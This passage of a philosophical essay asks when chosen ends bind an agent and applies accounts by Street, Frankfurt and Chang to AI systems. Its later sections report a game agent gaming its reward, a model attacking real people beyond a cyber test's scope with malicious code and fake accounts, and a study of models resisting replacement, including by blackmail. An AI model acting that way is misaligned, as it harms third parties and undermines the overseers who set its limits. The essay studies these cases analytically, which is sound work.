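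The stricter test avoids that result, but under it the woman's existing values settle which ends are worth having before she chooses. This is a prior order of ends by the definition given at the start, although it belongs to one person and could easily have been different. Street's account does not need an order that everyone shares, but it is not obvious that it can do without any order.

### The coherent Caligula

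The philosopher Allan Gibbard devised the best-known test for theories of this kind. His Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, aims to make others suffer. He knows the facts, reasons well, and has no other value that counts against torture. The historical emperor presumably wanted to stay alive, and so had some reason to make fewer enemies, but Gibbard's character has already taken all such reasons into account.

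*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) describes three responses. Kantians think that no such agent could exist. Realists think that he could exist and would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans think that he could exist and could have a reason to torture people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin counts this against the Humeans, because he thinks only realism can support our conviction that torture is always wrong.

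Street accepts the Humean result and defends it in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her defence is that strictly moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall. Torture could then be immoral even if Caligula had no reason overall to refrain from it. This makes the result easier to accept, since we can still condemn him, and our own values give us excellent reasons to restrain him. But it does not let us say that he is making a mistake.

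She also argues that realists are in no better position. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes a passage that compares realists to people who insist, without evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery. There could be countless coherent agents with strange values, such as Caligula, someone who lives to count blades of grass, and someone who lives to clasp his hands. If there are truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, most of these possible agents have missed them. The passage concludes that we have probably missed them too, since we have no independent reason to think we were lucky.

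*Moral Lottery* objects that a realist need not think our values and Caligula's are equally likely to be correct, as if they were lottery tickets. She can say that we know what pain is like and can tell that it is bad. Street would correctly answer that this judgment relies on the values in dispute, but we cannot defend our most basic beliefs about anything without relying on some of them. Even if the lottery argument works, it only casts doubt on independent values. It does not show that Caligula's attitudes give him reasons, because it could be that nobody has any reasons.

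Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, raises the objection with a less extreme example, a man who wants to be in agony for the next thirty seconds for its own sake. If reasons depend only on formal relations among a person's attitudes, he could have most reason to want this. Some philosophers reply that such people are rare. Chang compares this reply to a utilitarian's defence that punishing an innocent person will seldom maximise pleasure. Others reply that these agents would be so unlike us that we cannot trust our intuitions about them. This second reply has some force for Caligula, whose whole life would have to fit around cruelty, but much less for an otherwise ordinary person with one odd desire.

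Caligula is also an awkward example for anyone hoping to use Street's theory to defend self-chosen ends. He may have found that he valued cruelty without ever choosing to value it, and on Street's view he would have the same reasons whether or not he chose it.

### Ends a person cannot help having

Frankfurt thinks that philosophers rely too much on desire. In *The Reasons of Love*, he describes the notion as "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp", and adds three others: what we care about, what is important to us, and what we love. A man may want an ice cream and not mind if the desire passes. A woman who cares about her garden would be sorry to lose the desire to look after it, and might take steps to keep that desire alive. Frankfurt describes love as a disinterested way of caring about a particular person or thing, in which the lover identifies with the beloved's interests.

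Nobody can begin or stop loving just by deciding to. Frankfurt calls the resulting limits on what people can bring themselves to do "volitional necessities". A mother who cannot bring herself to sign adoption papers faces such a limit. An addict may also be unable to stop himself, but he can regard his craving as foreign to him, whereas the mother does not want to be able to sign. Frankfurt thinks the limit can bind her without making her less free because it comes from her own will.

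In lectures at Stanford in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) argued that love both provides our final ends and makes them legitimate. His essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009) concerns why it matters to have such ends. Someone who valued everything only as a means would find nothing worth doing, so final ends are useful to us even though we pursue them for their own sake.

This gives Frankfurt an answer to Regan's objection that an agent needs independent values to have any basis for choosing. He agrees that someone who cared about nothing could not work out how she should live, since she would need to care about something to recognise a good answer. But he thinks most people already care about a great deal by the time they ask how to live.

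The answer depends on the fact that caring is not a choice. The mother could perhaps try to weaken her attachment, and if she decides not to, that is a choice *about* her love, but it did not make her love the child. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that people do have a freedom to change what they care about, distinct from freedom of action and freedom of the will, and he gives the emotions a central part in explaining it. This is plausible over a long period. The woman could read about Victorian engineers and learn to notice ironwork, and in a year or two she might find that stations mattered to her, or that they still bored her. If she succeeds, her end comes from the interest she has developed, and her decision is only part of how she came to have that interest.

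Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, uses Frankfurt's idea against Korsgaard. Bernard Williams argued that a man who sees his wife and another person drowning has "one thought too many" if he first looks for an impartial principle that permits him to save his wife. Korsgaard can say that he needs no such principle, because being a husband is part of his practical identity. Moland replies that Korsgaard then bases his obligation on the threat that he will fall apart as a person, which is no better a motive than impartiality. If love is a final end, he saves her because he loves her. Korsgaard could reply that unity is only the form of his motive, as she can about the donor to famine relief. But Frankfurt's description is simpler and closer to what the man would say himself.

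Frankfurt's account also avoids Cohen's objection that whoever makes a law can repeal it. A father who forgets to collect the children he loves has failed by a standard that he cannot cancel at will, because he did not choose it. A defender of self-chosen ends who relies on this kind of stability therefore has to give up the claim that choice is what binds the agent.

Frankfurt still has to explain why an end that someone cannot avoid also has authority over him. He can reply that we need final ends and that love provides them. But this need supports only having *some* final ends, and a cruel or silly love could meet it as well as a good one. Susan Wolf argues that it also matters whether what we love is worth loving. If Frankfurt agrees, he needs values that do not come from love; otherwise, he faces much the same difficulty about Caligula as Street does.

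### When other reasons run out

Chang asks what gives a reason its force. The fact that a poker is hot may count against touching it because pain is bad, or because people want to avoid pain. Either way, Chang calls the reason *given*, since nobody made it a reason. By contrast, people create *will-based* reasons by willing that something be a reason for them. Chang's hybrid voluntarism holds that we have both kinds, but can create will-based reasons only when our given reasons don't settle what to do.

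Chang's *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* describes someone who has to choose between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. Philosophy offers the satisfaction of thinking about deep questions, and the circus offers the thrill of nightly stunts. She has investigated both careers thoroughly and cannot say that either is better. If they were equal, then raising the university's offer by $500 a year would make philosophy better, and she ought to choose it. But the choice would probably seem just as hard, which suggests that the careers were not equal.

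They also seem comparable. A dismal philosophy job would be clearly worse than a good place in the circus. If we improved that job in small steps, it would be odd for one step to make the two impossible to compare. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Once the given reasons have run out in this way, Chang thinks the person can will a consideration to be a reason for her. It might be the thrill of performing, or something as slight as her secret delight in wearing sequins. She may then have most reason to join the circus, while someone else in exactly the same position may have most reason to teach philosophy. Chang compares this to naming a baby. Parents make Winston their son's name by calling him that, rather than discovering that it is his name.

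Willing a reason also involves putting oneself behind it, which Chang says is not the same as deciding. In her 2013 paper, Jane has to choose between painting and banking, and the given reasons do not settle the matter. Jane thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she has most reason to paint. But without realising it she has put herself behind financial security, and so she has most reason to be a banker. On Chang's account, then, an act of will can be quite unlike a conscious choice. This leaves open whether Jane has created a reason or only revealed what she cared about all along.

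The first of Chang's two main arguments that we have this power concerns deliberation. If you are practically certain that you turned off the lights, it is irrational to go back and check. Yet someone practically certain that her reasons do not settle which career to choose may sensibly keep thinking about it, and tossing a coin would seem wrong. A coin toss would be fine for choosing between chicken pot pie and roasted squab. To explain the difference, Chang suggests that the person choosing a career has stopped looking for reasons and is making herself into someone with particular reasons, whereas for most people the choice of dinner plays no part in who they are.

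Her other argument is that realists have too little to say about hard cases. If Jane ought to be a banker and asks why, a realist may have to tell her that this is just how the reasons weigh up. Chang can add that Jane's own will made the difference. But a realist can say that Jane may reasonably choose either career, without supposing that one is better. This would also explain why sensible people disagree about what she should do.

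### How the limit is meant to work

Chang's restriction is supposed to prevent people from justifying whatever they like. The man who decided on Paris had reasons that favoured staying at home by 6 to 5. If reasons had exact weights like these, he could not create any reason to go, and Chang concedes that her theory would not apply in such a world. But she thinks reasons rarely have exact weights. If staying at home is better, but by no exact amount, the man can give himself an additional reason to go to Paris. This reduces the advantage of staying at home but can never remove or reverse it, so he still ought to stay.

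The same restriction applies to Cohen's Mafioso, though Chang has described it in two ways. In the earlier paper, the Mafioso cannot create any reason to harm his rival, because his given reasons forbid it. In the 2013 paper, he may create one, but it can never be strong enough to justify doing so. Chang adds that reasons are easy to come by, so it hardly matters if he has one that could never outweigh the reasons against harming his rival. Only the earlier version avoids the objection, raised by the poisoner example, that resolving on a crime should not add to the reasons for it.

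Chang also tries to justify the limit on grounds other than its usefulness in avoiding counterexamples. She thinks we have to exercise our freedom within the reasons given to us, just as we cannot make a wall disappear by willing it away. The comparison supports the claim that we cannot abolish given reasons, but it does not show that a new reason could never outweigh them, because someone who cannot remove a wall may still climb it with a ladder. If the man promised to meet a friend in Paris, this could easily make it right to go. Chang would say that a promise gives a reason because of a principle about promises, whereas a will-based reason gets its force from the will. That difference is real, but it does not explain why will-based reasons must always be weaker.

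Piller explains how decisions give us reasons by appealing to a principle that already holds, as with promises. Chang argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that this kind of explanation is inadequate, whether it appeals to social practices, principles, human interests or values, because it does not account for our special freedom to determine our own reasons. If she is right, her view gives choice a deeper role than Piller's does, though in fewer cases.

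Even so, Chang uses given reasons to explain why anyone should exercise the power. We may have a given reason to create will-based reasons, for example because it is good to have some control over what we ought to do. But nothing guides us towards creating one will-based reason rather than another, and she thinks asking for such guidance makes no sense, like asking what reason someone has to flinch rather than laugh when startled. This ends the regress that troubled self-legislation, but it also means that we cannot justify the part of the choice that is most up to us.

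Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, extends the theory to relationships and personal projects. You may have no special reason to give Harry a kidney when he is only your barista, but you may have one if he is your partner and you have committed yourself to him. Unlike a promise, this commitment needs no response from Harry, who may not even know about it. The same is true of committing yourself to learning the piano. Chang challenges Broome's contrast between promises and private decisions because she thinks a wholly private act can change what someone has reason to do.

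The examples of couples are not decisive, because partners usually rely on each other and most have also made promises. Chang says that someone could commit to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room. That case involves neither reliance nor promises, and it is far from obvious that the commitment would give her any special reason to offer him a kidney.

### Breaking ties without creating reasons

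Raz holds that when our reasons do not settle a choice, they still make several options eligible, and that we may then simply choose one. In his example, a banana is good for the heart and a pear is good for the immune system, and neither fact makes one fruit the better dessert. Someone can will to have the banana and eat it, but if her willing only explains how she came to choose it, it has not given her a new reason.

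Chang argues that Raz could not turn this into an account of how we come to have *most* reason to choose something. The potassium has already counted in favour of the banana, and counting it again after the choice would bias the comparison against the pear. We also cannot assume that willing an option always strengthens the case for it. Suppose someone must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and her reasons do not decide between the two. Willing the stranger's suffering may make hurting him worse. Chang therefore holds that we will reasons, not options. She thinks one fact can provide both a given and a will-based reason, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object.

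This reply works only if we need to explain how someone comes to have most reason for her choice. Raz could say that she doesn't need most reason. A person who had sufficient reason to join the circus can explain her decision by describing what attracted her, without claiming that choosing philosophy would have been a mistake.

Brunero attributes to Chang and T. M. Scanlon the view that intentions can break ties between well-supported options. He objects that this view involves bootstrapping, and he tries to deflect arguments for it that appeal to rational deliberation.

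The bootstrapping problem resembles the one in Broome's seven steps. Suppose the woman in Chang's example is still undecided between careers at noon, and a minute later she settles on the circus. She has told nobody and spent nothing. If her intention breaks the tie, she now ought to join the circus, and taking the philosophy job would be a mistake, though she could have accepted it without fault at noon. The restriction to well-supported options ensures that the result is not wicked or foolish, but it does not explain why changing her mind has become a mistake.

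Chang does not think a mere intention breaks the tie, but the difficulty remains if we say instead that, in the same minute, the woman willed the thrill of the trapeze to be a reason. Chang thinks bootstrapping is objectionable only when it justifies things that we plainly should not do. She imagines a world in which the only reasons concern how to tie one's shoelaces, and sees no harm in someone creating a reason to use a double loop. She adds that he can "untake" the reason if he changes his mind. The woman can presumably do this too, and take the philosophy job after all. If so, Chang avoids the unwelcome result because the new reason binds the woman only as long as she keeps it in force.

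Such a reason would still do more than Broome's requirement of coherence. While it lasted, she could weigh it against, say, the discomfort of living in a caravan. There is also some limit to how often she can withdraw her reasons, because Chang allows that someone who willed one thing this minute and another the next might not be a unified agent. But ordinary considerations may explain most of our sense that people should stick to such choices. Changing careers wastes training, disappoints other people, and may lead someone to trade one option for another until she is worse off than when she started. These are given reasons, and someone who chose by tossing a coin would soon have them too.

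### What the accounts imply about the tour

The three accounts give different verdicts on the railway tour, depending on what else we suppose about it. A poisoner is included for comparison.

| Case | Street | Frankfurt | Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman decides on the tour and nothing else changes | No reason | No final end | No reason, if the options must be on a par |
| After ten trips she cannot help caring about stations | A reason, if she takes stations to matter | A final end | A given reason, if her enjoyment provides one |
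| Stations and lighthouses have different merits, and she puts herself behind stations | A reason, if it fits her other values | No final end until she cares | A new reason to visit stations |
| A coherent poisoner is devoted to his plan | A reason | A final end | Never enough reason |

Chang's verdict on the original case is the hardest to determine. The woman had no reason for or against the tour, so stations and lighthouses had no merits to compare and were not on a par in the way the two careers were. In her earlier paper, Chang says that when there are no reasons at all, a person can only plump for something, and that this does not create reasons. But in the shoelace example she allows someone to create a reason even if no reasons bear on his choice of knot. If that is her considered view, the woman might create a reason to see stations even though she started with none. But Chang also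 says she believes that parity is necessary, which would rule this out.

Chang imagines a double who starts with the same given reasons as she does. One of them takes the sight of a rare steam train to be a reason and spends her free time train-spotting, while the other takes a rare stamp to be a reason and collects stamps. The tour example fits Chang's theory much better if the woman likewise sees something in both tours, perhaps architecture in one and sea air in the other, and if staying at home is also on a par with them. She could then acquire a reason to buy a timetable by putting herself behind the architecture, and that reason might outweigh the price. Neither Street nor Frankfurt gives the will this large a role.

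Even here, her decision does not quite create the reason. Street's theory requires her to take something to count in favour of the tour, Frankfurt's requires her to care about it, and Chang's requires her to stand behind some feature of it. She might decide to go without doing any of these. Chang's theory also needs given reasons to make the tour eligible. These reasons form a partial order of ends, which excludes poisoning and leaves the choice between stations and lighthouses to her.

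## When an artificial agent's goals would bind it

The woman with the railway stations chose her tour, whereas artificial agents mostly work towards ends that somebody else gave them. We can still ask whether such ends bind them, but it helps to separate whether a system has goals, whether it makes a mistake when it neglects them, and whether its goals give anyone else a reason. We can predict a chess program's moves by attributing to it the goal of checkmate, so in a useful sense it has that goal. If it loses its queen for nothing, it has played badly by the standards of chess, but it is far from obvious that it has failed to do what it had reason to do. Its goal also gives its opponents no reason to let it win.

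### What it takes to have a goal

Even a very simple system can have goals. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. The larva of a sponge has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. Chai and Railton are willing to call it an agent with a low profile, along with a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. A grain of sand that drifts along the same path as the larva is not an agent. Chai and Railton reserve self-reflection and self-regulation by norms for more sophisticated agents. Showing that a system has all seven capacities would therefore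 not settle whether its goals bind it.

Researchers have also tried to define what a machine intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. The test separates means from side effects, as Wallace wanted Broome to do. By the same test, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off too early, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

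Ward and colleagues show that we can infer such intentions from behaviour alone if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means it does what is best for its goals even when circumstances change. But such an agent never keeps an end while refusing the means. Korsgaard's complaint about the empiricists applies here, since whatever the agent does will count as pursuing its end. The definition is useful for finding out a system's ends, which is usually what its designers want to know. To find out whether a system can fail by its own standards, we would need evidence of its ends besides what it finally does.

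### Imposed, learned and adopted ends

The objective a system is given can differ from the disposition it learns. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung mentions systems that collected rewards in video games without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. In that example, the designers imposed the score as the objective, but the system learned a disposition to circle. It did not adopt either as an end on reflection, which would have required considering the goal and keeping it when it could have dropped it.

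*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to explain imposed ends. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts like beds, though much more complex ones, on which designers, trainers and users may impose conflicting ends.

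Once someone imposes an end, certain conditions become necessary for achieving it, as a house needs bricks and beams. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce where the system runs, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. Fourie adds that other unplanned behaviour may arise by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that we should manage such tendencies, for example by shortening the system's planning horizon, because we cannot remove them as we would a software bug.

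Fourie presents hypothetical necessity as an explanatory relation, not yet as a claim about practical reason, although it sounds like Kant's hypothetical imperative. If a bed slopes, the carpenter is at fault, not the bed. If AI systems are artefacts in just this sense, their ends may set a standard that their makers can fail to meet, but the systems themselves cannot be at fault.

The comparison with beds may not hold for every system, because an end's origin does not determine whether it binds. Many pianists started because their parents made them, and Reath allows that people drift into ends and only later affirm them. Chai and Railton note that for now people set most of an AI system's goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and leave it to find the sub-goals and plans. But they deny that agency requires goals to be set by others, since human beings and other natural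 agents also revise their final ends. An imposed end could in principle become an adopted one if the system could examine it and the result affected whether the system kept it.

Sanwoolu (2025) denies that AI systems can be autonomous in Kant's sense, because they follow laws as a result of their programming and cannot depart from what their causes determine. The appeal to causes is weak in a Kantian argument, since Kant thought that human actions, considered as events in nature, are also causally determined. The appeal to programming is stronger, but it holds only if the system cannot reject what training gave it. Sanwoolu thinks developers can still align AI with Kant's formula of universal law, which tells us to act only on maxims we can will as laws for everyone. If so, a system's conduct might conform to the moral law without the law binding the system.

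### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. In his example, a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, aims only to maximise the number of paperclips and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

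Dung defends the thesis against the objection that a superintelligence would be superb at moral reasoning and would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. In earlier work that Dung discusses, Railton suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its conclusions. The system might write the best papers in ethics and have no interest in acting on them. It could reconsider its goal, but giving it up would probably mean fewer paperclips, so the system would normally have no motive to change.

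People change their final goals, and Dung considers two explanations for this difference between people and machines. The first is that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. Hunger strikers make this hard to accept. The second is that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, which may not be true of human beings. The second explanation is more plausible for systems that learn by reinforcement, since developers can train them to optimise almost any reward, even one as simple as a game score. Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could also produce the ability to solve a broad range of complex, real-world problems.

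Another objection, from Olle Häggström, combines the claims that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first claim (moral realism), and 41% accepted or leaned towards the third. Dung answers that the third claim concerns what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the claim implies that its statement was not a sincere moral judgment, but not that such a machine is impossible.

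This debate is about which goals are possible and what could lead a system to change them, so it does not settle which goals bind. Parfit's man who does not care about his future may still have a reason to take his medicine, and a paperclip maximiser may have a reason to stop even if no argument could move it. Regan could accept the orthogonality thesis and still say that the maximiser is very skilled at pursuing something worthless. Street could also accept it, but on her view a coherent maximiser, if it values anything at all, would have most reason to make paperclips, just as Caligula has most reason to torture people.

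Korsgaard has more difficulty, because she argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity. She could say that the maximiser is a defective agent, or not an agent. Like Dung's point about sincere judgment, this might be correct, but it would not stop the maximiser from turning people into paperclips.

### Machines that respond to reasons, and machines without final goals

Some philosophers would like machines to reason about ends as well as means. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that optimise fixed objectives, which is that we, like King Midas, may not foresee what we are asking for. Russell proposes that machines should instead try to find out what we want and remain uncertain about it, which would give them an incentive to consult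 us and let us switch them off. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement but point out that people sometimes want pointless or bad things. They think machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and would not call a machine intelligent if it pursued pointless ends efficiently.

This does not refute Bostrom, because Wright and Sparks use "intelligent" to mean more than skill at achieving goals. They also do not claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense. But their proposal needs a prior order of ends, since a machine can assess whether an end is good only if there is already a fact about whether that end is good. The machine could also misjudge which ends are good, and if it did so confidently, it could be more dangerous than one that kept asking us what we wanted.

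Chai and Railton similarly want to align AI with core ethical and epistemic principles rather than with whatever its controllers want, since controllers can be malicious. They compare this to raising children, who at three or four begin to resist adults' requests that they consider harmful or unfair. They appeal to the social contract to explain why such principles would matter to the AI agents themselves. Agents with very different goals all need some freedom, security and resources, so they can benefit from restraining one another. An agent's reason to comply is therefore instrumental and depends on the goals it already has. Like Pauer-Studer's case for morality, it might not apply to an agent whom nobody could harm.

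The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) rejects final goals for both people and machines. It argues that rational people align their actions with practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice includes actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, and in a healthy practice good work tends to make further good work possible. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many types. On this view, it is mostly artificial to ask whether a proof is valuable for its own sake or for what others will build on it. Mathematicians promote mathematics by doing it well, and a person who cares about kindness promotes kindness in kind ways.

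If the essay is right, we should ask whether the woman has joined a practice whose standards apply to her, instead of whether her final end binds her. Someone who decides to visit stations for no reason has not obviously joined one. The account explains why a mathematician who fakes a proof to win a prize has gone wrong as a mathematician, but it is less helpful about whether she should have taken up mathematics. Some practices are also bad. The Mafioso's code, for example, has its own standards, and men who uphold it may bring up their sons to do the same.

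The essay treats moral virtues as practices that apply in every area of life, which would give grounds for condemning the code. But virtues that settle in advance which practices are worth joining serve as a prior order of ends. A similar problem arises for a machine devoted to mathematics, which could do more mathematics by taking over the world's computers. The essay suggests that mathematical practice has natural boundaries that exclude this, though it acknowledges that the issue is nuanced.

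### Three systems and five tests

This section considers three systems. The first is the game-playing program that maximises its score by going in circles. The second is a language-model agent that the woman asks to plan her railway tour and buy whatever it needs. Chai and Railton describe a similar agent that, when asked for a cinema ticket, looks up showings and reviews without further prompting before buying one. The third is a language model whose developers train it on an explanation of the values they want it to have. Anthropic published such an explanation for its Claude models in January 2026 and calls it a constitution. The document mostly replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

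The verdicts in the table are inferences from accounts of human agency. Korsgaard, Broome, Regan, Kant and Chang did not make these claims about these systems.

| Test | Score maximiser | Agent with a user's task | Model trained on explained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard: does it will its end, and could it fail by its own standard? | No. It cannot step back from the score and ask whether to pursue it. | Doubtful. The woman wills the tour, and the agent may only carry it out. | Possibly, if it could reject the values on reflection and its reflection governs its conduct. |
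| Broome: must its attitudes fit together? | Only if it has intentions. This would give it no reason to seek points. | Yes, if its plans are intentions. This would give it no reason to buy the timetable. | Yes, if it has intentions and beliefs. This would give it no reason to hold these values. |
| Regan: can it ask whether its end is worth pursuing, and is the end worth it? | No. It cannot ask, and the points are worthless. | It can generate an assessment, but by stipulation the tour has no merit. | The values bind it if they are good and it can recognise this. Training alone is not enough. |
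| Kant: does it have happiness or duty as an end? | Neither. It has no needs and no free will. | Not happiness, if it has no needs. Duty only if it has a free will. | The same. An explanation of duty does not supply a free will. |
| Chang: can it put itself behind a reason when its given reasons run out? | No. It breaks ties by a rule or at random. | Doubtful. Selecting one of two good routes is not enough. | Unclear. It would need a will that could stand behind a choice. |

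The score maximiser cannot stop pursuing its score, so if it had intentions, it would be like Broome's addict, who cannot stop intending to get his drug. By Broome's test, rationality would require it to intend the means. Oddly, this would put the simplest of the three systems under the strictest requirement. This illustrates why such a requirement is not a reason, since nobody would think it gave the program something worth doing.

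Suppose the agent planning the tour lists every station, notes that it cannot finish the plan without a timetable, never buys one, and reports that the job is done. If its plan and its note amount to an intention and a belief, it is incoherent in Broome's sense. It could become coherent by telling the woman that it was giving up the task. Because she relied on the agent, she could complain even if it had no mind, but her complaint would be about a failed service, as it would be if her printer had jammed.

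A human travel clerk would also get the end from her, but he could make it his own by agreeing to do the work. The fact that language models refuse some requests does not show that they adopt the tasks they accept, because refusing may itself be a trained disposition. Korsgaard would need evidence that the agent treats completing the task as a commitment it can keep or break. Chai and Railton doubt that chatbots have what this seems to require. They write that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness in a shallow way.

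Because Anthropic's constitution explains its reasons, a model can assess whether an argument against deception is good, rather than only follow or break a rule. But training on the argument also makes the model more likely to endorse it, so endorsement alone is poor evidence of reflection. Upbringing affects children similarly, yet some still reject what their parents taught them. For Korsgaard's purposes, it would matter whether the model could find one of the explanations inadequate and act differently as a result.

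Anthropic limits how far it wants such reflection to go. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Korsgaard criticised Parfit's Russian nobleman for taking similar precautions against his own later opinions. Anthropic has a better reason than he did, since nobody can yet verify that training has produced the intended values. A model that understood this could adopt the restriction as its own end for that reason, but the reason would have existed before the model adopted it.

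Chang's test raises a different difficulty, since it is not clear who the agent's choice would change. Chang's person who joins the circus makes herself into someone with particular reasons. An artificial agent may find a coastal route and a mountain route on a par and choose the coast, but it might choose the mountains if it ran again, and another copy of the same model might choose them at the same moment.

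### Happiness without needs

In the *Groundwork*, Kant presupposes that all rational beings have happiness as an end, but only if they are dependent beings, to whom imperatives apply. Dependent beings have needs that the world may fail to meet, and inclinations that may lead them away from what reason requires. A being that lacked nothing, as Kant conceived of God, would not have to work out how to become satisfied. It would also need no imperatives, since it would do what reason requires anyway.

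AI systems depend on electricity and hardware, but that dependence does not by itself give them happiness as an end. It is a hypothetical necessity in Fourie's sense: a system must have power if it is to complete its task. The needs Kant has in mind affect whether a being is satisfied with its existence, and we have no good reason to think that a server is dissatisfied when someone unplugs it. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to believe that AI agents have conscious experiences such as pain and pleasure, though they stress how little anyone understands about consciousness.

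We can infer that Kant's counsels of prudence do not apply to a system without needs. It has no happiness to neglect, so it lacks one of the three kinds of prior order. But it differs from Kant's God because it can still make errors and act badly. If it had free will, the moral law would apply to it, since Kant thinks that law holds for rational beings as such.

Kant's argument for a duty to promote other people's happiness starts from each person's own wish for help, so it would be hard to apply to an artificial agent that never needed help. Such an agent could perhaps will that nobody help anyone, and Kant would then have to rely on his claim that people are ends in themselves. The lack of a wish for help also matters for designers who hope that a machine will be considerate because it has learned what it is like to be in need.

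### Stated values and actual conduct

Asking a model what it values does not settle whether those values govern its conduct. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour, and no real-world harm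 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. They studied the model's actions and reasoning during the task and asked it directly about the test's scope. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

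This looks like weakness of will, except that the model may not have the conflicting attitudes at the same time. Wallace's man buys the rum while thinking he should not. The model attacks even though it answers, when asked, that the attack would be harmful, but the researchers' question may have produced a judgment that played no part in the model's processing during the attack. The model's invalid justifications also resemble those of Kant's man with gout, who tells himself that health may not make him happy after all. Rationalising of that kind would require the model to be protecting some judgment from scrutiny, and bad reasoning under pressure to finish a task could produce the same text.

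Researchers could narrow this down by looking for cases where the model states, during an attack, that the target is real and that it ought to stop. The conflict would then at least occur within a single episode. They could also use Ward and colleagues' test by guaranteeing the model the protected data without an attack. If the attacks then stopped, we could conclude that the model had intended to get the data and that any harm to the maintainer was a side effect or a means.

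Even then, we would not know whether its stated values bound it. A person who says that stealing is wrong and then steals may still be bound by the rule against stealing. We can call her act a mistake only because the rule applies to her even when she breaks it. Perfect consistency would not show that a system's values bind it either, since a thermostat behaves consistently without being bound by any values. The evidence helps show which dispositions the model has and whether people can rely on what it tells them.

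Training a model on different values changes its behaviour. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compares three constitutions. One, based on Aristotle's ethics, gives priority to the agent's own rational deliberation and has it treat every instruction as something to judge rather than as a command. Another, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, has the agent leave all ultimate ends to humans. The third is a generic set of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

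The researchers had an AI system criticise and revise answers using each constitution, then trained the models on the revised answers. Sometimes the constitutions led to the same conduct for different reasons. When someone asked how to steal a wallet, the model with the virtuous constitution refused out of integrity, and the one with the subordinate constitution refused because theft would harm the society it served.

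They differed more when the researchers tested for conduct that could endanger humanity if a much more capable system engaged in it. One test used 779 items to measure whether the models would endorse certain statements, such as ones about seeking power or welcoming restrictions. Another used 50 scenarios in which a user pressed the model to give up some resource or authority. A further 240 scenarios gave the model staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it. The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and used larger models for the tests of behaviour.

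Models trained on the virtuous constitution endorsed risky statements most often, and those trained on the subordinate one did so least often by far. The virtuous models also resisted significantly more than the subordinate ones in the scenarios. But the subordinate models, which leave their ends to other people, were more willing to help users with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons or misinformation.

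The score for the email scenarios counts a model as acting against a decision if it blackmails someone or if it argues or asks for reconsideration. A conscientious employee might argue or ask for reconsideration, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. Del Pinal and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not show what ultimate goals such a system would have or how it would treat us.

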